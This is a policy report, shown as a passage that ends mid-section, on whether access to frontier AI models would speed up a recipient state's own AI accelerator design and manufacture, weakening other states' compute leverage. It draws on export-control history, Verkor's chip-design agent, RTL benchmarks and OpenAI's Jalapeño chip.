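# Frontier AI access and a recipient state's own AI chip industry

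## What compute leverage is and how an AI chip gets made

Compute leverage is the influence that a state or coalition has because others depend on it for AI chips or the means to make them. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. A few firms in a few countries control the supply. Nvidia and most of its main rivals are American, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced chips they design, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Since October 2022, the United States and several partners have used that concentration to limit what China can buy.

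States could also trade access to AI models. A government that agrees to limits on AI, such as a cap on the size of the systems it trains, might ask in return for access to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Customers usually reach these models through the developer's own service. In this report, "the recipient" means the state that gets the access, together with its companies and institutes.

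Such a bargain could undercut itself, because frontier models write and check code, which is a large part of chip design. If access speeds up the recipient's own design and manufacture of accelerators, the states that control chip supply lose some leverage over the recipient, even if it never uses the models to train a rival system. No study appears to have measured the size of this effect.

### The argument and its critics

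The argument starts from the claim that control over chips gives control over other things. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a guest commentary on six years of restrictions, concludes that they have given Washington outsized leverage over the technology. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models, also argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent but lack the chips, and that a large American lead would give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), addressed to the US Commerce Department, argues that controls yield the most leverage if the government applies them immediately, while the gap between American and Chinese chips is wide. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories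 it writes about, which is a reason to read its estimates with some care.

Chips can also serve as an inducement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The few states that produce advanced chips would withhold them from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". China would get a path to looser restrictions if others could verify its assurances. The paper stresses that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. That matters for any long-running bargain because a state with a large stockpile has less reason to keep its promises.

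Compute leverage lasts only while the recipient cannot make enough good chips itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that if China builds its own leading-edge chip industry, American export controls will no longer work as intended. It also suggests that the controls have probably made China try harder to do so. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, makes the same claim with more confidence. Anthropic disagrees, pointing out that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls. It also sees little evidence that these programmes will challenge the American lead. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* suggests that Beijing buys American chips when it can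 and builds its own industry regardless, which would fit both observations.

Frontier models may shorten the time that the recipient needs. Anthropic's 2026 paper predicts that advanced models will "compress research and development (R&D) cycles in semiconductors", along with biotechnology and materials. This single sentence, which gives no figures, is the nearest thing to a direct statement of the concern. It is also about a country that leads in AI. Applying it to a country that receives access under an agreement assumes that the access is broad enough and lasts long enough for serious engineering work. Anyone can already run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, without asking permission, so the agreement adds only the difference in capability between the best open-weight models and the frontier.

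Help with chips differs from help with training models. A laboratory that wants to catch up can collect a stronger model's outputs in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation still requires chips, and Anthropic notes that a tighter supply of compute would hamper it. A recipient that builds up its chip industry increases its supply of compute. It could keep every promise about training, let only its circuit designers use the service, and still end the agreement needing fewer foreign chips. If the supplier later withdrew access, the recipient would keep the designs, the software tools and the more practised engineers. Ordinary engineering queries also would not look like the bulk collection that developers try to detect.

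Most of the published criticism concerns how much leverage there is to lose. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on who may query advanced models and at what scale. On that view, model access is itself a means of control, and giving it away gives up some control whatever the effect on chip-making. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs a critical mass of compute rather than parity, but it also expects a single frontier training run to require millions of GPUs by 2030, which would make chip supply a tighter constraint again. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its beliefs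 about the rivalry. If these critics are right, faster chip-making in a recipient state does less damage than Anthropic's framing implies, because the leverage was already weaker. They leave open whether frontier models do speed up chip-making, and by how much.

### From architecture to a working accelerator

The design of an AI accelerator starts with its architecture, which determines how many arithmetic units the chip has, which number formats they handle, how much memory sits nearby and how data moves between them. This work requires experienced engineers. Architecture has improved chips more than smaller transistors have, according to two estimates reported in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), though the estimates differ widely on how much more. Nvidia estimated that over a decade, smaller transistors improved the running of AI models by a factor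 of 2.5, while changes in architecture, including a move to less precise numbers, improved it by a factor of 400. A rougher estimate, which compares recent Nvidia chips and holds precision fixed at 16 bits, gives factors of 4.9 for transistors and 7.2 for architecture.

Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the chip does in each clock cycle. They usually write it in a language called Verilog, and the work resembles software engineering.

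Verification comes next and is the most expensive part of design. Engineers simulate the RTL, compare its behaviour with a reference, and formally prove parts of the logic. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites a common estimate that verification takes more than half of total spending. Verification gets this much money because a bug found after manufacture means paying for another production run, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. The main input is again labour, though engineers also spend some time waiting for simulations, which run slowly and occupy many servers. Some chips still have errors when they are manufactured. Synopsys (2025) reports that at least 58% of application-specific chips needed a respin (a corrected version) in 2024, though it sells verification tools and so has an interest in a high number.

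Layout turns the RTL code into a physical chip design. Electronic design automation (EDA) software converts the code into logic gates, places them on the silicon and routes the wires between them. Engineers adjust the design and rerun the software until signals arrive on time and the chip stays within its power and area limits. The software needs a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describe what a given manufacturing process can make. Layout therefore depends on proprietary data as well as labour, and the manufacturer decides who gets that data. Engineers save the finished layout as a GDSII file. Releasing that file for manufacture is called tape-out.

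Most companies that design chips own no factory, so they send their design files to a foundry, a company such as TSMC or China's SMIC that manufactures other companies' designs. The foundry first makes photomasks, which work like stencils. It then builds up the circuit on thin discs of silicon (wafers) by depositing material, shining ultraviolet light through the masks, etching the pattern and repeating the cycle, which takes hundreds of steps in total. Foundries name each generation of this technology, or process node, in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), though the numbers no longer match any physical dimension on the chip. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which ASML sells for more than $100 million each.

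Machines are the main input to fabrication, but a foundry must also learn to run each new process with few defects. It learns this from its own production data and the habits of experienced staff. The measure of success is yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Grunewald and Phenicie report initial yields of 10–20% for Samsung's first 3 nm process and 60–80% for TSMC's, although both firms could buy the same lithography machines. Research for one leading-edge node costs close to $10 billion, according to TechInsights' *Cost Explorer* (2025). Building a 2 nm factory adds about $28 billion, according to an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), reported by Tom's Hardware.

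The processor is a small part of what an accelerator costs to build. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead in the underlying memory technology. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on one base, and virtually all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that memory made up 63% of component spending on the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, packaging 15% and logic chips 13%. Memory and packaging both depend on machines and on proprietary know-how. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer leaves the foundry about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging, assembly and testing take about eight of those weeks. The ten weeks don't include the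 time needed to make the wafer.

Finally, an AI chip needs software. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation of an AI model, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular accelerator. Without good kernels the hardware sits partly idle, and Grunewald and Phenicie count Nvidia's software among the main reasons for its dominance. Engineers can start writing kernels before the first chip comes back from the foundry.

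Estimates of the total cost of designing an advanced chip vary by a factor of ten. Krishna and colleagues put a new leading-edge design at well over $400 million and 18 to 36 months, with a team of hundreds. They call these figures widely understood but cite no source, and they build a chip-design agent that is more appealing if design is expensive. IBS estimated $725 million for a fairly large 2 nm chip, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Semiconductor Engineering doubts the whole series of IBS estimates, arguing that if the earlier figure of $542 million for a 5 nm chip were right, only two or three such chips would exist. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has worked with chip start-ups, knows of several that produced chips on TSMC's 7 nm process for $50–75 million,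 including software and tape-out. Part of the spread comes from comparing different kinds of chips. A start-up's first chip is much more modest than AMD's MI455X, which has 320 billion transistors across 12 logic dies (separate pieces of silicon), and hundreds of millions of dollars seems plausible for a chip of that class.

The evidence on design time is a little clearer. Grunewald and Phenicie, who asked people in the industry, say that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, and note gaps of 27, 15 and 15 months between the first four generations of Google's TPU. Synopsys reports that companies that used to release a new AI chip every 18 to 24 months now aim to release one every 12. Teams can work on two generations at once, so the time between releases doesn't show how long a design takes, but companies are under pressure to design chips faster. SemiAnalysis, in its primer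 on design software, describes a bottleneck at the design stage because chips are growing more complex and schedules are shrinking while engineers remain scarce.

### Export controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of accelerators above a performance threshold, along with advanced chipmaking equipment and some design software. It also barred foreign foundries that use American tools from making such chips for Chinese customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of these rules as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced chips. The United States had been pressing the Netherlands since 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands announced wider equipment controls of their own. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China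 AI Race* recounts that Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same as its best chips but had slower connections between chips. Nvidia sold them to China legally until the rules were revised in October 2023. In 2025 the US government restricted another Nvidia chip, the H20, and the sale of chip design software. But it has also opened a licensing route for the stronger H200, on condition, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, that exports to China do not reduce the capacity available to American customers. Accounts from 2026 conflict on whether the controls cover cloud computing. American Action Forum writes that they now extend to remote services, while Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese firms were training models in South-East Asian data centres because the law covers chip sales but not remote access. American Action Forum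 also reports a new kind of restriction in 2026, on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The House Select Committee on the CCP in the US Congress found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that gaps in the rules on servicing allow its factories to keep restricted tools running.

### A sanctioned state and a state with foundry access

These controls affect possible recipients very differently. A sanctioned state, of which China is the main example, cannot order advanced accelerators from TSMC or Samsung and has to manufacture them at home with the equipment it can get. A state with foundry access, such as India, has no frontier model and no leading-edge factory, but its companies can send a chip layout to Taiwan or South Korea and pay for the wafers. The table lists the main input to each step for both kinds of state. The assignments are judgements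 based on the process above, and no one has measured them.

| Step | State with foundry access | Sanctioned state |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, RTL | Engineering labour | Engineering labour |
| Verification | Engineering labour, some waiting | Engineering labour, some waiting |
| Layout and tape-out | Engineering labour, with the foundry's PDK | Engineering labour, with a domestic PDK |
| Process development | None: the foundry has done it | Proprietary data and machines |
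| Fabrication | Waiting time | Machines |
| HBM | Waiting time, in a queue of buyers | Machines and proprietary data |
| Packaging | Waiting time, in a queue of buyers | Machines |
| Kernels | Engineering labour | Engineering labour |

A model behind an online service can replace some engineering labour but not an EUV machine. For the state with foundry access, labour is the main input to nearly everything it has to do itself. Suppose design takes 24 months, and fabrication, packaging and testing take another 6. If frontier models halve the design time, the first accelerators arrive after 18 months instead of 30.

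Cheaper design also especially helps this kind of recipient because it is likely to order few chips. A $400 million design cost adds $4,000 to each accelerator in a run of 100,000, but $400 in a run of a million. Halving that cost would save $2,000 per accelerator in the smaller run and $200 in the larger one. Krishna and colleagues observe that companies now forgo designing many potential chips because the expected volumes are too low, and cheaper design would make some of those chips viable.

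In a sanctioned state the first chip of a new design might also arrive sooner, but the number of chips depends on other things. Roughly, the accelerators that it can make in a year, N, are the smallest of three quantities:

N = min(W × d × y, H ÷ h, P)

W is the number of wafers the state's factories can process, d the number of accelerators each wafer could supply if every chip worked, and y the yield. H is the number of HBM stacks the state can make or obtain, h the number each accelerator needs, and P the number of accelerators its packaging lines can finish. None of these terms measures the speed of design. In China's case, Anthropic names the limits as missing EUV machines, the servicing of older lithography equipment and the lack of HBM at scale. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions.

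Better design does help a sanctioned state in other ways. A more efficient architecture gets more computing out of each chip, and estimates cited by Grunewald and Phenicie suggest the gain can be large. Designers can also build in spare circuits, so that a chip with a defect in one part can still be sold. CSIS describes Nvidia doing this routinely. Such techniques raise the effective yield of each wafer without new machines, but they don't increase the number of wafers.

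Faster design is thus worth more to the state with foundry access, but that state also remains more exposed to its suppliers. It needs HBM and advanced packaging, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed over 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025. With a domestic design, the state would no longer have to buy Nvidia's products, but it would still depend on TSMC, the memory makers and the governments that can decide whom those companies supply. For example, two Chinese accelerators, Huawei's Ascend 910 and Biren's BR100, matched Nvidia's A100 in some respects. Both were made in foreign foundries, a route that the rules of October 2022 closed.

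## Verkor's agent that turns a specification into a chip layout

Verkor sells Design Conductor, an AI agent that turns a written description of a chip into a finished layout. An agent is a program that lets a language model work through a long task on its own. The model writes a file or runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next action. If such an agent worked reliably on full-size accelerators, a state with foundry access could use frontier models in place of much of the design team it would otherwise have to hire.

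Verkor ran the first version of its agent in December 2025, and Krishna and colleagues described it in March 2026. They believe it was the first agent to build a complete, working processor from specification to GDSII. Also in December 2025, Zang, Song and colleagues surveyed the field in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* and found that no agent based on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human help. Verkor's processor was far smaller than an industrial chip, and the company did not send it for manufacture.

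### A small processor in 12 hours

Verkor's only instructions to the agent were a 219-word document. It specified a processor core, VerCore, that runs the basic 32-bit instructions of RISC-V (an open instruction set) plus multiplication. The core had to use a five-stage pipeline, which splits the work on each instruction into stages so that several instructions can be in progress at once. It also had to average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, aim for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz and score as high as possible on CoreMark, a standard speed test for processor cores. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, a compiler, open-source layout software and Spike, a RISC-V simulator that supplies the correct result of any instruction. For the layout it used ASAP7, a PDK for a 7 nm process.

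The agent began with a design proposal that described what each pipeline stage does and how the stages pass results to each other. A separate model session then reviewed the plan for the multiplier. It traced seven situations cycle by cycle, including a multiplication followed by an instruction that needs its result. The review listed two major concerns but no critical faults.

Next, the agent wrote the RTL one module at a time. For each module, it wrote a testbench (code that feeds inputs to a circuit and checks the outputs) and fixed the module until the tests passed. It then built a larger testbench that ran whole programs on VerCore and compared the processor's state and memory accesses with Spike's.

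Krishna and colleagues describe one bug that this comparison exposed, in which the third value VerCore wrote to a register was wrong. The agent converted the simulator's signal record into a table, wrote a Python script to find the first mismatch and traced the cause to a jump instruction. VerCore had jumped to the right address, but it had already fetched the next instruction from the old address and failed to discard it. A human engineer would debug this fault in much the same way. The method needs a trusted reference, which Spike provides for RISC-V but which a new kind of accelerator lacks.

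Once the test programs passed, the agent ran the layout software and read the timing reports, which list the slowest signal paths on the chip. It changed the RTL to shorten those paths and ran the software again. Its changes included a four-stage multiplier, which could run at 2.57 GHz by itself, and extra wiring that passes a result early to an instruction that needs it. The agent also took several variants of the core to GDSII and compared the results. The best one lost one cycle when the program branched, while others lost two.

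After 12 hours, VerCore ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and scored 3261 on CoreMark, which Krishna and colleagues compare to an Intel Celeron from 2011. They stopped the run after the agent had used an undisclosed number of tokens (the units of text that models process), so a longer run might have reached the target speed. The core covers 0.0028 square millimetres without its caches. The paper's title describes VerCore as able to run Linux, but the test programs named in the paper are CoreMark and MD5, a short checksum routine.

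The paper first criticises the models' weak architectural judgement. They often designed the early passing of results so that the slowest path was too long, and noticed only when they saw the timing report. Once, when a design missed its timing target, the agent started to rebuild the pipeline with more stages before looking for a simpler cause.

The models also sometimes read Verilog as if it were ordinary software, in which lines run one after another, although it describes circuits that all operate at the same time. In one case the agent reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would give a shorter signal path, which does not follow. The agent eventually corrected such mistakes using timing reports, but this took extra time and tokens.

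Finally, the specification had to be very exact. Without the line about 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor that still met every other requirement. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects will remain critical. Architects are the people a recipient with little chip industry is least likely to have.

### An inference accelerator in 80 hours

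In May 2026, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presented a rebuilt agent that used frontier models released the month before. The most relevant of the four designs it reports is VerTQ, a circuit for running language models.

When a language model writes text, it keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. VerTQ is a circuit that sits between a processor and its memory and compresses this cache by a factor of 4.3, using Google's TurboQuant algorithm. It also carries out attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens, directly on the compressed data. Memory is the largest component cost of current accelerators, so a circuit like this could be useful, although Verkor intends it for cars, drones and robots, not data centres.

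Verkor gave the agent the TurboQuant papers, an existing software version and about a page of instructions that named the target chip, clock rate and number formats but left most of the architecture open. The agent worked for 80 hours and produced VerTQ, a design with 5,129 floating-point arithmetic units and a 240-cycle pipeline. The target was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user can reprogram after manufacture but which runs more slowly than a custom chip. VerTQ reached the requested 125 MHz. Verkor estimates that the same design would take up 5.7 square millimetres in TSMC's 16 nm process.

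Testing VerTQ was harder than testing VerCore because the correct answers were less clear-cut. VerTQ uses 16-bit numbers where it can, so its results differ slightly from those of the reference software, and the agent had to work out whether each difference was harmless rounding or a bug. It found at least one bug, in a unit that computes exponentials. It tested the whole system with data from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and ran all 36 of the model's layers, but with a context of only 64 tokens. Krishna and colleagues attribute the short context to a shortage of simulation servers and suggest that a server farm could test a context of 32,000 tokens. Compressing the KV cache matters most when the context is long, so the test did not cover the conditions the circuit is designed for.

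Verkor reports the cost of each run relative to VerCore's. The table gives those ratios, with token use measured by price.

| Design | Token cost | Run time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore (first version) | 1 | 1 | 1.48 GHz on ASAP7 |
| Addition of network data inside a switch | 0.8 | 0.3 | Full line rate in simulation |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | 2.1 | 0.75 | 896 MHz on an FPGA |
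| AES encryption core | 4 | 4 | 3.2 GHz on ASAP7 |
| VerTQ | 12 | 6.7 | 125 MHz on an FPGA |

Verification and timing used the most tokens, just as they take the most labour in a human team. The adder is a very small circuit, but it cost twice as much as the whole VerCore processor because the agent ran 918,000 test cases on it. The switch cost the least, and Verkor wrote by far the most detailed instructions for it, which suggests that a human engineer had already done much of the design work. Without a dollar figure for VerCore, these ratios can't be converted into the actual cost of any design.

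The new agent had different faults from the old one. When asked how many floating-point units a design contained, it could spend 20 minutes rechecking the code before giving an answer it already had. It sometimes proposed complicated RTL changes when a small change to a layout script would have been enough, and sometimes set too high a target clock rate. The paper's main criticism is that human review is now the bottleneck, and the only remedy it offers is for designers to think through the key constraints at the start.

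They also claim that the new version "effectively solves" the problem of architectural judgement. VerTQ offers some support, since the agent arranged the circuit to limit slow connections between the FPGA's separate dies. Independent evidence from *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested whether agents could predict which of several candidate designs would perform best, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the right order and −1 the reverse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1 on a unit that fetches data in advance and −1 on the layout of a processor's caches. On two tasks that involved mapping work onto an accelerator, it scored 0.6 and −0.4. Only 16 of 80 runs produced enough data for this check, and GPT-5.5 ran without Verkor's software, so the result does not refute the claim. But it suggests that the underlying models still judge architectures unevenly.

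### From a layout to a chip

Neither of Verkor's papers reports a fabricated chip. VerCore's layout uses ASAP7, an academic PDK that imitates a 7 nm process closely enough for research. No foundry manufactures with it, so a real 7 nm chip would need a foundry's own PDK, and its clock rate would probably differ. VerTQ's 125 MHz figure comes from the FPGA maker's layout software, and Verkor does not report running the design on a physical FPGA. Manufacture would also test the effects of heat, supply voltage and variation between chips, which simulation only approximates.

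The designs are also only small parts of an accelerator. VerTQ has no HBM interface, no links to other accelerators and no general matrix engine. Krishna and colleagues say very large designs pose no particular problem, because the agent also fixed faults in a more complex processor with a 13-stage pipeline, but they give no figures for that work. Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026), in *LLMs in Digital EDA*, reviewed 46 systems and concluded that current approaches struggle to scale to industrial designs. One study they cite found complete failure beyond about 3,500 lines of code. Verkor's newer agent may well do better, but nobody outside the company has published a test of it.

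Some engineers also objected that VerCore was an easy task, because the models' training data probably included open-source RISC-V processors. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious but do not test it. The objection is weaker for VerTQ, since they know of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant.

In the first paper, Verkor forecasts that teams with such agents will tape out the most complex chips in 3–6 months, down from 18–36. This is a vendor's forecast about its own product, but it's worth working out what it would require. Let h be the share of today's schedule that an agent does not shorten, and s the factor by which it speeds up everything else. The new schedule, as a fraction of the old one, is then

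h + (1 − h) ÷ s

This is Amdahl's law, which Krishna and colleagues also invoke. For the forecast to hold, the project must take one sixth of its original time. If the agent does its share ten times faster, the human share h can be at most about 7%, which is less than two months of a 24-month project. Even if the agent's share took no time, h could not exceed 17%. All the human review, the debate over what to build and the negotiation with the foundry would have to fit into that share. Since the authors name human review as the bottleneck, 3–6 months looks optimistic for a large accelerator in the near future.

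If Verkor's forecast held and fabrication, packaging and testing still took six months, a state with foundry access would have its first chips 9–12 months after starting. A much smaller gain, such as the halving of design time assumed earlier, would still matter to such a state.

### A similar processor for $9.80

Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, tried something similar as an unaffiliated researcher with one workstation, free design software and a $200-a-month Claude subscription. The agent ran mostly on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and the larger Opus 4.6 helped to plan the pipelined design. Hsu wrote specifications of 50–100 lines, and the agent produced everything else.

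He reports four runs. In the first, the agent built a simple processor that completes one instruction per cycle and laid it out for an older 130 nm process. In the second, it built a five-stage pipeline like VerCore's for the same process. In the third, it moved that pipeline to ASAP7 without changing the RTL and reached 1.50 GHz. In the fourth, it aimed for a higher clock rate but reached only 1.55 GHz. Together the runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes and used $9.80 of tokens at Anthropic's public prices. Every design passed 40 standard RISC-V tests, both as RTL and as a gate-level circuit after layout.

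Hsu's core is simpler than VerCore because it has no multiplier, and he gives no CoreMark score, so the clock rates alone do not show that his processor is as good. He also ran each design only once and did not formally prove that the final circuit matches the RTL. He mentions ten earlier runs, not yet published, that averaged 2.8 RTL bugs each before the agent fixed them. Hsu writes that he used about four orders of magnitude fewer tokens than Verkor, but that comparison is shaky because Krishna and colleagues never say how many tokens the VerCore run used. They say only that an agent must be able to work through "many tens of billions of tokens".

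Even so, the replication shows that anyone who can buy a subscription can now design a small processor of this kind, so an agreement on frontier models would add little at this level. It would affect chip design only through harder work that the best models can do and cheaper ones can't.

### Benchmarks of RTL work

Verkor chose its own tasks, so benchmarks from other groups are a better guide to what models can do in general. Some of these benchmarks also compare frontier models with open-weight models that the recipient could run without frontier access.

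The most widely used hard benchmark is CVDP, a set of 783 problems that Nvidia's hardware engineers wrote. Scores have risen quickly. *ChipCraftBrain* (Eryilmaz, 2026) cites a baseline of 33.56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 302 code-writing problems, in a single pass without tools. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, March 2026) reports 58.61% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also in a single pass and probably on the same problems, since its percentages fit a set of 302. A month later, Eryilmaz reached 94.7% with a system that feeds error messages back to the model for up to five rounds. He works for ChipCraftX, which makes the system. Part of his gain over the baseline comes from newer models.

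Feedback from tools seems to explain much of the rest, but only if the model uses it well. Yubeaton and colleagues gave models a compiler and a simulator on a separate set of problems, and most did slightly worse with the tools than without them. Clearer instructions on how to proceed brought Gemini back to 47.61%, about level with its score without tools. Its successful attempts were also much more likely than its failed ones to include a simulation, which fits the way Verkor's agent works.

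Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) report the latest CVDP scores in *BEHAVE*. They tested only the category in which a model writes RTL from a specification, and let each model write, test and revise its design over up to 60 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 95.7% of the problems and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 93.0%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Wu and colleagues had corrected inconsistencies in the specifications. On the team's own set of 60 new, harder problems, DeepSeek solved 88.3% and GPT-5.6 Terra 85.0%. The team also trained Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, on hardware tasks, which raised its score on the new problems from 55% to 75%.

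These results suggest that frontier access would barely help a recipient write ordinary RTL modules. But Wu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-6 Astra, and their test problems are small compared with a real accelerator.

The gap looks very different in Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChiProgramBench*. Their benchmark hides a working circuit behind a simulator. The agent can send signals to the circuit's pins and read the outputs, and it has six hours to build a replacement. The 18 circuits include four from AI accelerators, among them a matrix engine and an attention engine. The score r for an attempt that passes every hidden test is

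r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (P₀ ÷ P) × (A₀ ÷ A) × (D₀ ÷ D)

where P, A and D are the power, area and delay of the agent's circuit, and P₀, A₀ and D₀ those of the original. An attempt that fails any test earns at most 0.5, in proportion to the tests it passes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.48 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.45. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stayed below 0.07.

That is the same DeepSeek model that kept up with GPT-5.6 Terra on RTL from a specification. One explanation is that Gou and colleagues test long experiments and reasoning about hidden behaviour, where frontier models have a larger lead. Another possible explanation is the software around the models, since GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's own agent program and the Chinese models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The software seems unlikely to account for a gap this large, but the benchmark does not separate the two explanations.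 Design teams also don't usually need to reconstruct a hidden circuit, because they normally have a specification. The task is closer to what a company would do to replace a licensed component whose source code it could not see.

Even the leading models rarely produced a circuit that passed every test. Across all six models, 12.0% of attempts passed when the agent had no description of the circuit, and 14.8% passed when it had one. Another 16 attempts scored above 99% on the tests but failed at least one case, which in a manufactured chip could mean a respin. The median passing circuit used 1.22 times the area and 1.52 times the power of the original. With equal delay, such a circuit would score 0.77. An accelerator with that much overhead would still work but deliver less computing per wafer and per watt. This would hurt a sanctioned state more than others, because it can't simply order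 extra wafers.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, found a similar weakness in simpler designs. They gave 32 models 202 tasks from two older benchmarks, with five attempts at each, and converted the resulting code into logic gates. They scored working designs from 0 to 100 by how closely the area and delay matched an expert's version. A design with 20% more area and the same delay scores about 91. Counting the best attempt at each task, Gemini 3 Pro led with 85.1 and the best open-weight model scored 63.0. Averaging the attempts instead lowered scores by 3.7 to 22.1 points. The models received no feedback from tools, which puts them at a disadvantage compared with Verkor's agent. Both benchmarks are public, so the models may have memorised some answers.

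Scores fall further on larger and more interconnected designs. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that older benchmarks use modules of 10 to 76 lines, while industrial modules typically exceed 10,000. Its modules average 62 lines but contain about 14 times as many logic cells as those in a popular older benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 30.74% of them in January 2026, and no model solved more than two of the nine processor components on its first attempt. Every model failed when asked for a complete design made of several modules. Those models had no tools and are now several releases old, so the scores probably understate what an agent could do today.

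High pass rates do not remove the need for verification, because many of the tests are weak. *GateTruth* (2026) planted faults in the reference designs of an existing benchmark and found that the benchmark's tests caught only about 57% of the faults. It could not check CVDP this way because the public release lacks the correct designs. Youngman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.2% of AI-written designs that had passed their tests failed a formal check that they matched the reference.

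RTL benchmarks also leave out analog circuits, which handle continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. Accelerators need them for clocks and for fast connections to memory. Frontier models do surprisingly well at analog design. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 met the full electrical specification in 117 of 150 attempts, or 78%, while the weakest of the 15 configurations did so in 8%. The tasks take hours, but the designs are tested only in simulation.

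### The missing comparison with human engineers

None of these studies compares hardware engineers who use a model with those who don't. Verkor and Hsu report what an agent produced, but neither gave the same task to a human team. Benchmarks measure the share of problems solved, which doesn't convert into months saved on a real chip. OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with help from its own models, but a single product has no comparison group either.

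A useful trial would randomly assign teams to design the same accelerator block with a frontier model, with the best open-weight model, or with no model, and measure the time until each design passed an independent set of tests. If the open-weight group finished nearly as fast as the frontier group, withholding frontier access would protect little compute leverage at the design stage. Results from *BEHAVE* suggest this might happen for routine modules, while those from *ChiProgramBench* suggest a large difference on harder work. Accelerator projects include both kinds of work, but nobody has measured the proportions.

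## OpenAI's first chip, designed with help from its own models

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first accelerator, built for inference, or running trained models. OpenAI designed it with the American chip company Broadcom and used its own models throughout the project. Jalapeño is much better evidence than Verkor's small processor about the kind of chip that compute leverage depends on, because it is a full-size accelerator that TSMC has manufactured, while Verkor's processor exists only as a layout file. Most public information about Jalapeño comes from OpenAI, which sells the models used in the project.

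The most detailed outside account, *OpenAI Jalapeño* by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for SemiAnalysis, puts Jalapeño's peak speed at 13.4 petaflops (13.4 thousand trillion operations per second) on 4-bit numbers. A processor die of similar size in Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, reaches 17.5 petaflops on the same TSMC process but draws more power. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell. Shan, Xie and Nanos watched some of these tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They also consider Blackwell a slightly unfair comparison, since Rubin uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño. Even so, they note that first chips are usually not competitive at all, and this one seems to be.

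### What the models did before tape-out

OpenAI's engineers began using models on the design in early 2025, starting with one that would count as weak today. OpenAI names o3-mini as that first model, while IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*, a Chinese news report on the same announcement, names GPT-4o.

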